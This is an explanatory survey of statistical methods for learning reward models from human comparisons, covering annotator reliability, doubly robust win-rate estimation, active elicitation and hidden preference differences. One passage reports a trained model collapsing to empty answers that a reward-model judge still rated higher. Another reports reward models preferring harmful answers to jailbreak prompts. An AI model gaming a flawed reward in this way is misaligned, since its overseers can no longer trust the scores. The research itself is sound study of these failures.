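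Developers who model human preferences have less to work with than pollsters do. Pollsters know that party predicts votes, have good estimates of each group's share of the electorate, and can eventually check their work against an election result. A developer seldom knows which traits predict a taste for long answers or how common those traits are among users, and has no official count to check against. *Forecasting with non-representative polls* expects traditional random polls to remain invaluable, and recommends adjusted opt-in polls for uses such as tracking opinion continuously at low cost.

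### Why preference learning cannot avoid a model

A developer has a stronger reason than a pollster to start from a statistical model. A pollster could in principle interview every voter, but nobody can compare all the responses a language model might write. The reward model has to predict the comparisons that nobody made, and Royall described survey estimation in the same way, as predicting the values that were not observed.

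Developers have also already paid for their existing data. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue that developers could learn much more from their logs. They describe a program that sends hard questions to a large language model and easy ones to a smaller one. A plain average of users' ratings may then make the large model look worse. Comparing the two models on questions of similar difficulty can remove this error, provided the log records whatever the program used to choose between them. Frauen and colleagues leave open whether real logs contain enough of this information.

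A third reason is that many errors in feedback have a structure that a better model could represent. The standard Bradley–Terry model is too simple. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* finds more circular preferences than chance would create in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two language models. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. Researchers have responded by modelling the annotators, the process that generated the responses, or what people are judging.

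### Annotators who differ in reliability

A common extension gives each annotator *j* a reliability β:

$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B\text{ by }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The estimator computes the scores and the reliabilities together, based on how well each person's choices agree with a ranking fitted to the whole group. It gives erratic annotators' choices less influence, so the developer does not have to discard anyone's data.

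The model assumes that annotators share one set of values and differ only in how consistently they apply them. Suppose most people choose a plain answer over a technical one 88% of the time, and a doctor chooses the technical one 88% of the time. The doctor is just as consistent as the others, but the model can fit the doctor's choices only with a negative β. If the developer allows only positive β, the doctor's β falls to nearly zero and the model treats expert judgment as noise.

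A single β per person also implies that someone careless about poetry is equally careless about medicine. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background, and others that learn separate values for each person or group. These versions can fit the doctor, but they need many more comparisons per annotator.

### Correcting a prediction with weighted errors

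Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to limit the error that results when part of the statistical model is wrong. Their method estimates how often people would prefer a new language model's responses to those of the reference model, which wrote the responses in the dataset. It needs a preference model, which predicts people's choices, and an estimate of how likely the reference model was to write each response.

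$$\text{win rate}=\text{predicted win rate}+\text{average of }\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)(z-\hat{g})$$

In the correction term, *z* is 1 if the first response won the recorded comparison and 0 if it lost, and *ĝ* is the predicted probability that it wins. The weight *w* for a response is the new model's probability of writing it divided by the reference model's. The correction therefore gives the preference model's errors on real choices more weight when the new model is more likely than the reference model to write the response. Survey statisticians correct a working model in much the same way, using weights from the sampling design.

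For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one long and one short. The reference model writes them equally often, and the new model writes the long one 80% of the time. People prefer the long answer 70% of the time, so the new model's true win rate is 56%, counting identical answers as half a win. A bad preference model that predicts 50% for every pair gives a win rate of 50%. In the recorded comparisons between a long and a short answer, the long answer has a weight of 1.6 and the short one 0.4, and the long answer wins 20 points more often than predicted. Each such comparison adds half the difference between the weights times the prediction error, 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 points on average. These comparisons make up half the data, so the correction is 6 points, which raises the estimate to the true 56%.

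The correction fails if the developer also believes, wrongly, that the reference model wrote the long answer 80% of the time. Both weights are then 1, so they don't change the estimate.

| Preference model | Estimate of the reference model | Estimated win rate (truth 56%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% |
| Right | Wrong | 56% |
| Wrong | Right | 56% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50% |

Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it is right in large samples if either component is right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of 10% produce a bias of the order of 1%.

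Xu and colleagues tested this on artificial film reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 68.1%. Over 500 simulations, the estimates were fairly accurate when either component was right. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly shrank after 800 comparisons. They also used the estimator to train language models. In summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model beat seven variants of direct preference optimization in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. The gains were less even on general dialogue, where a version that used the Bradley–Terry model beat the standard reward-model method 57% of the time but only matched direct preference optimization. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence about what people prefer.

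The guarantee assumes that the reference model had a reasonable chance of writing anything the new model writes. If training produces a kind of answer that never appears in the dataset, the method has no recorded errors with which to correct its prediction for that kind of answer. Double robustness also doesn't correct for annotators with unusual tastes, because the method estimates the tastes of whoever made the recorded choices.

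### What people judge when they compare

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question a different assumption. When people compare short clips of a robot or game character, researchers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that people look at the quality of the decisions. Their measure is regret, which is how much a clip's actions fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results,

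$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big[\text{rewards in the clip}+V(\text{end})\big]$$

where *V* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point on.

Suppose a character loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips begin five steps away. In one clip the character takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The regret of the good clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the bad clip is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference into the logistic formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the good clip.

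Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices made according to regret reveals which behaviour is best, whereas choices made according to partial return sometimes do not. In the goal example, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step adds the same amount to both clips' total rewards, so the predicted choices stay the same. But a character trained on the new reward would avoid the goal for ever to keep collecting points.

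The regret model keeps the logistic curve and adds two assumptions about people. The first is that they can recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks. The second is that they ignore luck, so that a winning lottery ticket still counts as a bad purchase. Knox and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a delivery van earns money for reaching its destination and loses it for hitting a sheep. They taught participants the rules and payoffs and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model's average loss on held-out choices was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made.

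This is a modest gain in prediction, but it mattered in practice when data were scarce. With small training sets, the regret model learned to drive the van nearly perfectly more often than the partial return model did, though both always did so with larger sets. Even that result depended on how the data were collected. Knox and colleagues had gathered a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, which had driven worse than a van moving at random without them.

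The implications for chatbots are less clear, since people usually compare whole responses rather than sequences of moves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for training language models on feedback can be derived from either assumption. Switching to regret may therefore change how researchers interpret the scores without changing the system they train.

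### How much a wrong model of people matters

All these models are simplifications, and the case for them weakens if a small mistake about people can cause a large mistake about what they value. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether this happens with demonstrations, where a system infers someone's goal by watching them act.

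Hong and colleagues first show that, for any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose goals the system still gets badly wrong. This person is strangely drawn to the exact actions in the dataset, but only under certain goals. The affected range of actions is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but every observation falls inside it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person very unlikely.

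Their second result rules out abrupt quirks of this kind. It assumes, roughly, that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{error in the human model}$$

where the error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and assumed behaviour, and *c* measures how sharply the observed behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound, so better models of people bring a predictable benefit.

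Experiments supported the second result. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and the error in the inferred reward rose smoothly with the size of the bias. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers brought their assumed model of the players closer to this behaviour, they inferred the pad's position more accurately.

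These tasks had only one unknown number to infer, whereas a reward model has billions of parameters. The constant *c* can also be very small for comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it depends on the product of the probabilities of the two possible choices, which is 0.25 for an even split but 0.0001 when one response wins 99.99% of the time. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three options. If A beats C 99.99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, the model implies that A beats B 99.5% of the time. If an error of about two percentage points lowers the first figure to 98.01%, the model implies that A and B are almost evenly matched.

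The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases, and a system that either knew the type of bias or assumed random noise. Wrongly assuming random noise did far more harm than the biases themselves. A short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward because they have not noticed a larger one further off, and a system that assumes they saw both will conclude that they prefer the small one.

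This is a good argument for modelling people more carefully, but it requires knowing which bias is present. Hong and colleagues could tell that their model was improving because they had placed the landing pad themselves, and Knox and colleagues had taught their participants what each outcome was worth. A developer who fits a richer model to ordinary feedback has no known values to check it against. The new model may predict the recorded choices better, as the regret model did, but the developer still has to find out whether its scores are closer to what people value.

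## The case for letting a model choose the next question

A developer who doubts a reward model can pay for more comparisons, but many of the answers will only confirm what the model already predicts. In active elicitation, the current model chooses the next comparison. This third position borrows from the other two. It changes how developers collect data, as Neyman recommended, but it picks questions with a statistical model instead of a random draw, much as Royall once used a model to pick hospitals. The main argument for active elicitation is the cost of labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) notes that in fields such as medical assistance, each label may need an expert's careful judgment.

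### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and tone. In a language model the features are usually the numbers in its last layer, of which a small model has about 4,000. Write η for the weights and *z* for the feature contrast, which is the features of response A minus those of response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins with probability

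$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta^{\top}z}}$$

Let *y* be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), and its slope with respect to the weights is (*y* − *p*)*z*. The Fisher information, which measures how sharply an answer pins down the weights, is the average square of that slope. Since the average of (*y* − *p*)² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), the result is

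$$I=p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$$

A comparison with an even split has *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25, while one with a 95/5 split has 0.0475. With the same feature contrast, the even comparison provides about 5.3 times as much information, so 100 even comparisons give as precise an estimate of a weight as 526 95/5 comparisons.

The feature contrast also matters, so a developer should not always look for even splits. For example, two answers might differ only in length, with each extra 100 words adding 1 to the score.

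| Difference in length | Predicted share for the longer answer | Information about the weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| 100 words | 73% | 0.20 |
| 240 words | 92% | 0.44 |
| 500 words | 99.3% | 0.17 |

People split evenly between two identical answers, so we learn nothing from comparing them. The best question here has a fairly predictable result, because the larger contrast between the answers more than makes up for the lower variance in people's choices. The ideal comparison is between answers that differ a lot in their features but are almost equally preferred overall, such as a long, stiff answer and a short, friendly one.

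### Choosing a set of comparisons

A developer learning several weights needs comparisons that complement each other. D-optimal design, a standard method for planning experiments, chooses the comparisons that maximise the determinant of their summed information matrices. This shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. The table shows four ways to spend 100 labels on two features, length and tone, when the weights are close to zero and every comparison splits about evenly.

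| 100 comparisons | Information on length | Information on tone | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long and formal against short and informal | Only their sum is known | Only their sum is known | 0 |
| 90 differing in length only, 10 in tone only | 22.5 | 2.5 | 56 |
| 50 differing in length only, 50 in tone only | 12.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| 50 long and formal against short and informal, 50 long and informal against short and formal | 25 | 25 | 625 |

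The last plan is best because every answer gives information about both weights, and the two kinds of comparison together separate the effect of length from that of tone.

The information depends on *p*, though, and *p* depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore start by fitting the weights to a varied first set of comparisons. They then calculate how much each remaining comparison would raise the determinant under those weights, ask the one that would raise it most, and refit. Some earlier methods avoid the problem by leaving out *p*(1 − *p*), but this gives a 95/5 comparison the same value as an even one.

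Liu and colleagues choose the annotator at the same time. If annotator *j* has reliability β, the information becomes

$$I=\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^{\top},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j\eta^{\top}z}}$$

A less reliable annotator can provably be more informative than a more reliable one. When two answers' scores differ by 2, an annotator with a reliability (β) of 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a β of 3 does so 99.8% of the time. The first is nearly five times as informative, because the frequency of their mistakes indicates how large the gap is, whereas the second would almost never err on a gap of 2 or 4. For a gap of 0.5, the more reliable annotator is almost six times as informative.

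Liu and colleagues infer that developers should not send legal questions only to lawyers. Their reasoning supports mixing annotators if non-lawyers judge as lawyers would but with more noise, though it is poor if their tastes differ, because β cannot capture differences such as the doctor's preference for technical answers. Choosing annotators this way may also be unfair, since the most informative people to ask are not necessarily those whose values the model should reflect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) covers how to divide a labelling budget among different kinds of people.

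### What the model does not know

Zhao and Jun object that D-optimal design considers only how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the score gap for one pair of answers lies somewhere between 1 and 5, and for another between −0.2 and 0.4. The first range is much wider, but the winner of that pair is already clear. Zhao and Jun want to know which answer people prefer in every pair, so they divide the uncertainty in each gap by the size of the gap and ask about the pairs where this ratio is high. On real and synthetic preference data, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones.

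Near-ties take many labels to settle, however, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If only direct comparisons of the two answers were informative, distinguishing a preference from an even split would take about 18 labels at 73% and about 1,500 at 52.5%. Zhao and Jun have to assume there are no exact ties, since no number of labels would settle one.

A prediction of 50% can also mean two different things. People may really be divided, or the model may not know what they prefer. Developers can separate these cases by training many reward models that fit the existing data about equally well. If all of them predict 50%, another label is unlikely to change much. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but one answer would help to tell which half is right. The expected information gain measures this difference:

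$$\text{gain}=H(\text{average prediction})-\text{average of }H(\text{each prediction})$$

Here *H* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits in the second. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a study of robots, adopted this measure because an established alternative could select pairs of options that people found equally good.

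### Questions that serve the model in training

All these rules are designed to learn people's preferences as accurately as possible, but a developer mostly needs accuracy where it would change the language model's behaviour. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) show how a sensible-looking rule can fail to provide this. An "optimistic" algorithm favours answers whose advantage over a benchmark is still uncertain. If there is one good answer and two equally bad ones, and the good answer is the benchmark, the algorithm favours the two bad ones and keeps asking people to compare them with each other, which never reveals that both are worse than the good one. Li and Yan prove that this can go on for a very long time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight τ of 0.1, the algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying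 far from the best behaviour for about 11,000 rounds. They propose comparing a response from the newest version of the model with one from the previous version, so that the label bears on the uncertainty that guided the update.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, address the same need by changing how the language model writes the responses for comparison. Developers usually draw both from the current model. Feng and colleagues do so half the time. Otherwise, they draw one response from a version of the model that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a version that partly undoes it. At each step of writing, the two versions adjust the raw score *h* that the current model gives to a possible next word:

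$$h^{+}=(1+\tau)\,h-\tau\,h_{\text{start}},\qquad h^{-}=(1-\tau)\,h+\tau\,h_{\text{start}}$$

If training has raised a word's raw score from 2 to 3 and τ is 0.1, the versions use 3.1 and 2.9. The difference is small for one word but adds up over a whole response.

PILAF corrects for the shape of the logistic curve, which is flat at both ends. If the true score gap is 1 and the reward model puts it at 0, the predicted share is 50% when it should be 73%, and training corrects the error strongly. If the true gap is 4 and the model puts it at 3, the predicted share is 95% when it should be 98%, so training corrects the error only weakly. Yet the gap is off by 1 in both cases, and the language model learns from the scores. PILAF compensates by producing pairs with large predicted gaps more often. In the exact version of the method, the increase is proportional to 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is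 the predicted share, so the increase for a 95/5 pair is 5.3 times that for an even pair. This factor is the inverse of the one in the Fisher information, so the two cancel out. Feng and colleagues prove that a training step on the resulting labels points, to a first approximation, in the direction that most improves the true objective.

They tested a simplified version on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, with a separate reward model supplying the labels in place of annotators. In one test they collected labels in large rounds and compared the methods in the second round. In the other they collected new labels at every training step. The overall score is the reward minus 0.1 times the drift from the starting model, and higher is better.

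| Source of the two responses | Rounds: reward | Rounds: drift | Rounds: overall | Every step: reward | Every step: drift | Every step: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current model | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Predicted best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| One current, one starting model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
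| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

In the first test, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training and so about 40% fewer labels, though generating the responses took about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. The gain is consistent, but the proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the simulated annotators did, and people may not.

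Other work on direct preference optimization also favours lopsided pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* that a prompt can change the language model only slightly if a preference model predicts a near-even split between every two responses to it. "Are you an AI assistant?" is such a prompt, since the answers barely differ. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on the half of a dataset with the most varied predictions, it had a length-corrected win rate of 36.2% on a standard benchmark, against 34.9% for a random half. In another experiment, training on the top 10% of prompts gave 34.3%, and training on the full dataset gave 32.5%. They call the labels in that experiment human, but the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes the dataset, UltraFeedback, as AI-generated feedback.

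This doesn't contradict the Fisher information. Both approaches exclude near-identical answers because they have almost no feature contrast. The approaches differ on pairs with a large contrast and an obvious winner. A reward model learns little from the label for such a pair, but a language model that still writes the losing answer can learn a good deal from it.

### Two tests that seem to disagree

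Two studies reach very different conclusions about active elicitation. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report that their method at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain from active elicitation over picking comparisons at random, although each cycle of asking and updating took 20.2 times as long.

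| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Offline training, with all responses from the starting model | Random pairs of responses from the current model |
| Models trained | One, with 9 billion parameters | Four, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Training method | A reward model and a language model, updated together | Direct preference optimization, with no separate reward model |
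| Source of labels | A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 |
| Selection rule | The pair, out of 16 responses, on which 100 reward models disagree most | The prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap |

The baselines explain much of the disagreement. Asghari and colleagues changed several things at once, but they also tested versions with only some of the changes. One version updated both models after every 64 labels but chose its pairs at random. It did much better than offline training, so choosing the questions can explain only part of the tenfold gain. Adding the selection rule improved the results further, but they show this only as a curve, without a figure. With the frequent updates, performance eventually collapsed unless they added a small constant to the training signal. They also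 project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, but this projection is for all the changes combined and extends the fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 labels in the experiment.

In Oh and colleagues' study, both random and active selection used fresh responses from the current model. Their random baseline therefore resembles the improved version in the DeepMind study, and their result shows only that one selection rule did not improve on that baseline. The rule often did worse than random selection. With GPT-5 as both annotator and judge, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection.

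The two rules also select nearly opposite kinds of pairs. The DeepMind rule picks pairs on which plausible reward models disagree, which are the pairs with high information gain. Oh and colleagues' rule picks pairs for which a single model predicts a large gap. They took it from earlier work by Muldrew and colleagues, but *CoAct* (2026) describes that method as picking the pairs with the least certain predictions. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one variant, so their study is good evidence against that variant but weak evidence against measuring disagreement among many models. Other variants may also need less extra computation, since the DeepMind method added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

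Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of active selection. When they trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to avoid harmful answers, random selection sometimes caused the model to collapse. With two of the reward models as judges, random selection lowered accuracy on general tests by an average of about 10 and 12 points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. In one run the model ended up giving only empty answers, yet the judge scored them above the original answers more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may stabilise fragile models. Their full results are more mixed. Random selection also led to collapses in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but so did active selection in some of the tests on general instructions. Each setting had only three runs, so a single bad run could account for most of such a difference.

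Neither study used human annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a small test on control tasks in which a crowd of people compared the movements of simulated machines. None of the active methods beat the version of itself that chose questions at random. This is only weak evidence against active selection, because the methods were built for a single annotator and none of them predicted the crowd's choices well. Still, the large gains come from simulated annotators who always have a preference and always apply the assumed formula.

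### Near-ties, blind spots and later inference

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that a learner has to observe choices near the point of indifference, because only those choices show exactly where that point lies. But real annotators find close calls hard, so the questions that best identify a preference are often the ones people are least able to answer. An even split may mean that people hold firm but opposite views, that they like both answers equally, or that they have no settled view and are guessing. The Bradley–Terry model assigns all three cases the same *p* and therefore the same information.

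Small annotator habits do the most damage when people are almost evenly split. Suppose 48% of people prefer the longer of two answers, but one annotator in ten picks the longer one without reading. The recorded share is 0.9 × 48% + 10%, or 53%, so the longer answer appears to win even though most people prefer the shorter one. The same habit could not reverse a clear preference. A rule that keeps selecting near-ties will collect many labels on such pairs, and those labels will increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

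Measuring disagreement among reward models helps, because the models will eventually all predict an even split on questions that people answer by guessing, and the rule will then select other questions. But if the guesses lean towards longer answers, the models will learn that bias as a preference. Developers can also let people decline to choose. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), another study of robots, combined a rule that favours answerable questions with an "About Equal" option.

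Active elicitation also relies on its model to choose questions, which can hide the model's errors. In the earlier example of circular preferences among A, B and C, the Bradley–Terry model wrongly predicts an 88% win for A over C if nobody compares the two. A rule that looks for near-ties will skip that pair, although asking about it would show that the model is wrong. D-optimal design would choose that pair next, by a narrow margin, because nobody has compared the two directly. Royall's first advice, to sample only the largest hospitals, had the same weakness as the near-tie rule, since it left out the hospitals that could have shown the model to be wrong.

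The resulting dataset is also harder to analyse, because earlier answers determined which questions came later. Of 1,000 pairs on which people are evenly divided, about 63 will by chance get five identical answers in a row. A rule that treats a pair as settled after five identical answers will never correct these errors, and anyone who later counts clear preferences in the data will find too many. Ordinary margins of error do not account for the way questions were chosen. The one Zhao and Jun start from, for instance, assumes that the comparisons do not depend on earlier answers. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimates settle around the true weights even when the method picks its own questions, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the features can express what people value. Their survey describes reliable inference from adaptive data and differing annotators as a largely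 open problem.

If the rule always selects the top-ranked pair, weighting cannot correct the data afterwards, because no other pair had a chance of selection. A developer can avoid this by reserving part of the budget for random questions. If 2,000 of 20,000 labels go to comparisons drawn at random from the pool, they give an estimate of the overall preference share with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, regardless of the model assumptions used to choose the other 18,000.

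## What comparisons cannot reveal, however many are collected

A random sample of comparisons shows accurately how often people choose one answer over another, but not necessarily why. If answers A and B each win half the time, everyone could be torn and choosing at random, with equal odds, or half the people could always pick A while the other half always pick B. If each person answers once and nobody records who they are, these two populations produce the same data at any sample size. Asking each person twice distinguishes them, because people repeat their first answer 50% of the time in the torn population and 100% of the time in the divided one.

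A chatbot can safely give either answer if each user is torn, but any single answer will disappoint half the users if the population is divided. A better estimator can't determine which case applies, because both cases would produce the same records. So a developer has to ask whether the existing kind of data identifies the quantity they want before choosing between new data and a new model.

### What an even split means

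Pukdee and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons identify the share of people who choose each answer in every pair compared. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what that share does not reveal. They add a third population, in which people have no preference and guess because the form requires a choice.

| | Torn | Divided | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
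| Choose A when asked once | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give the same answer twice | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Decline to choose, if allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated questions and an option to decline to measure how much of the disagreement is lasting and how many people have no preference. Repeated questions alone can't separate people who are torn from people who are guessing. With only an option to decline, people who are torn can't be told apart from people who disagree with each other. Lopsided results are also ambiguous, though they leave a narrower range of explanations. If 73% choose A, everyone may lean towards A to the same degree, 73% may always choose it, or 46% may prefer it while the other 54% guess.

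They also derive a simple measure of lasting disagreement between people:

$$\tau=2\times(\text{rate at which two people disagree}-\text{rate at which one person disagrees with themselves})$$

OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons. If each contractor had also reversed 10% of their own choices when shown the same comparisons again, 17 of those 27 percentage points would reflect lasting differences. Repeating 1,000 comparisons across the dataset would typically estimate the 10% to within about one point. Classifying an individual comparison takes much more data. The theoretical guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs when the comparison's τ is 0.1 away from the cutoff. In simulations with clearly separated cases, 64 or fewer repeated pairs were enough when combined with 512 single answers.

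The method assumes that, given a person's tastes, their second answer doesn't depend on their first. If half of the torn people remembered their first answer and repeated it, 75% would give the same answer twice, and the population would look partly divided. Two annotators with the same values may also keep disagreeing because they read the instructions differently.

### Hidden differences and the average preference

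Many developers want a model that is best for users on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows why comparisons may not identify such a model. The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. Those from high-income families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

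Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and all students choose whatever is worth more to them.

| Value of mentioning the grant | High-income students | Low-income students | Average | Share who choose the mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant matters greatly to those eligible | −1 | +20 | +3.2 | 20% |
| Grant matters slightly to those eligible | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | 20% |

The two rows have the same comparisons but different best policies on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no algorithm can always rank responses by their average value.

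Their proof covers people who always choose what they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to people who choose with some randomness, including those who follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, the option worth 1 to 70% of people and −10 to the rest wins 51% of comparisons despite an average value of −2.3. It would also win 51% if everyone valued it at 0.05.

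Standard training instead ranks responses by their *Borda count*, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. The name comes from a voting rule, and the count is a response's average win rate against the others. An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how this can differ from average value. Three equally large groups of readers judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average value |
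|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it ranks first even though its average value is the lowest. The logistic curve flattens out, so a preference three times as strong produces fewer than three times as many extra wins.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. Shirali and colleagues treat the average as the natural target, though they say the choice is social as well as technical. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the Borda count has another weakness, because it depends on which responses the developer happens to show.

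Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two groups and three responses. The second response has the highest average value, but the first beats the third more often, 57% of the time compared with 52% for the second. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the first response to the top of the ranking, even with unlimited data. They then looked for such reversals using estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top choice for 136.

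### Recovering the hidden differences

The simplest remedy is to record the context. Anthropic collected one dataset in two parts, asking annotators to choose the more helpful response in one and the less harmful response in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each part and a third on the combined data, without labels showing which instruction applied. They tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness judgments. But the harmlessness model was useless for judging helpfulness, so a developer would want to keep both parts and label them.

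They also offer an estimator for cases where nobody recorded the context. It gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one, and the range widens when similar comparisons have inconsistent results. Observed features explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the researchers used the two parts separately, but only 53% when they combined them. Scoring responses by the low end of the range cut one version's jailbreak rate from 32% to 13% without making it worse at judging helpfulness.

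This is good evidence for refining estimators, since the researchers collected no new data. But the estimator shows only that something unexplained affects the choices. The definition of hidden context includes ordinary noise, so a wide range of scores could mean that people disagree with each other or that individuals are torn between the options.

To estimate average value, a developer needs to know more about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues find that linking pairs of answers from the same person is enough for a partial correction, because the links show how much preferences vary between people. A full correction is possible if someone from every group judges each pair. Suppose half of users value a long answer at 1 more than a short one, and the other half value it at 3 less, so the average is −1. In anonymous data the long answer wins 39% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model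 interprets as a gap of −0.45. If one person from each group judges the pair, we can use the cases where they agree:

$$\frac{P(\text{both choose long})}{P(\text{both choose short})}=e^{1}\times e^{-3}=e^{-2}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is −2, the sum of the two groups' values, and half of that is the true average. But these two people agree only 29% of the time. With more than three groups, Shirali and colleagues prove that any method of this kind that trains the language model directly must discard every comparison on which the groups disagree. They suggest fitting a reward model for each group and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute to train.

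In a test with simulated users who preferred different lengths, the method based on agreement raised a reward model's accuracy from 89.6% to 93.9%. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the researchers kept drawing labels until all three user types agreed.

Another approach is to show each person three responses and ask for the best. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) explains why this helps even if each person answers only once. Suppose each step from short to medium to long adds 2 points of value for half the population and subtracts 2 for the other half. Comparisons between any two lengths then split 50/50, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when people choose among all three, 44% pick the short response, 12% the medium and 44% the long, whereas people who didn't care would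 pick each a third of the time.

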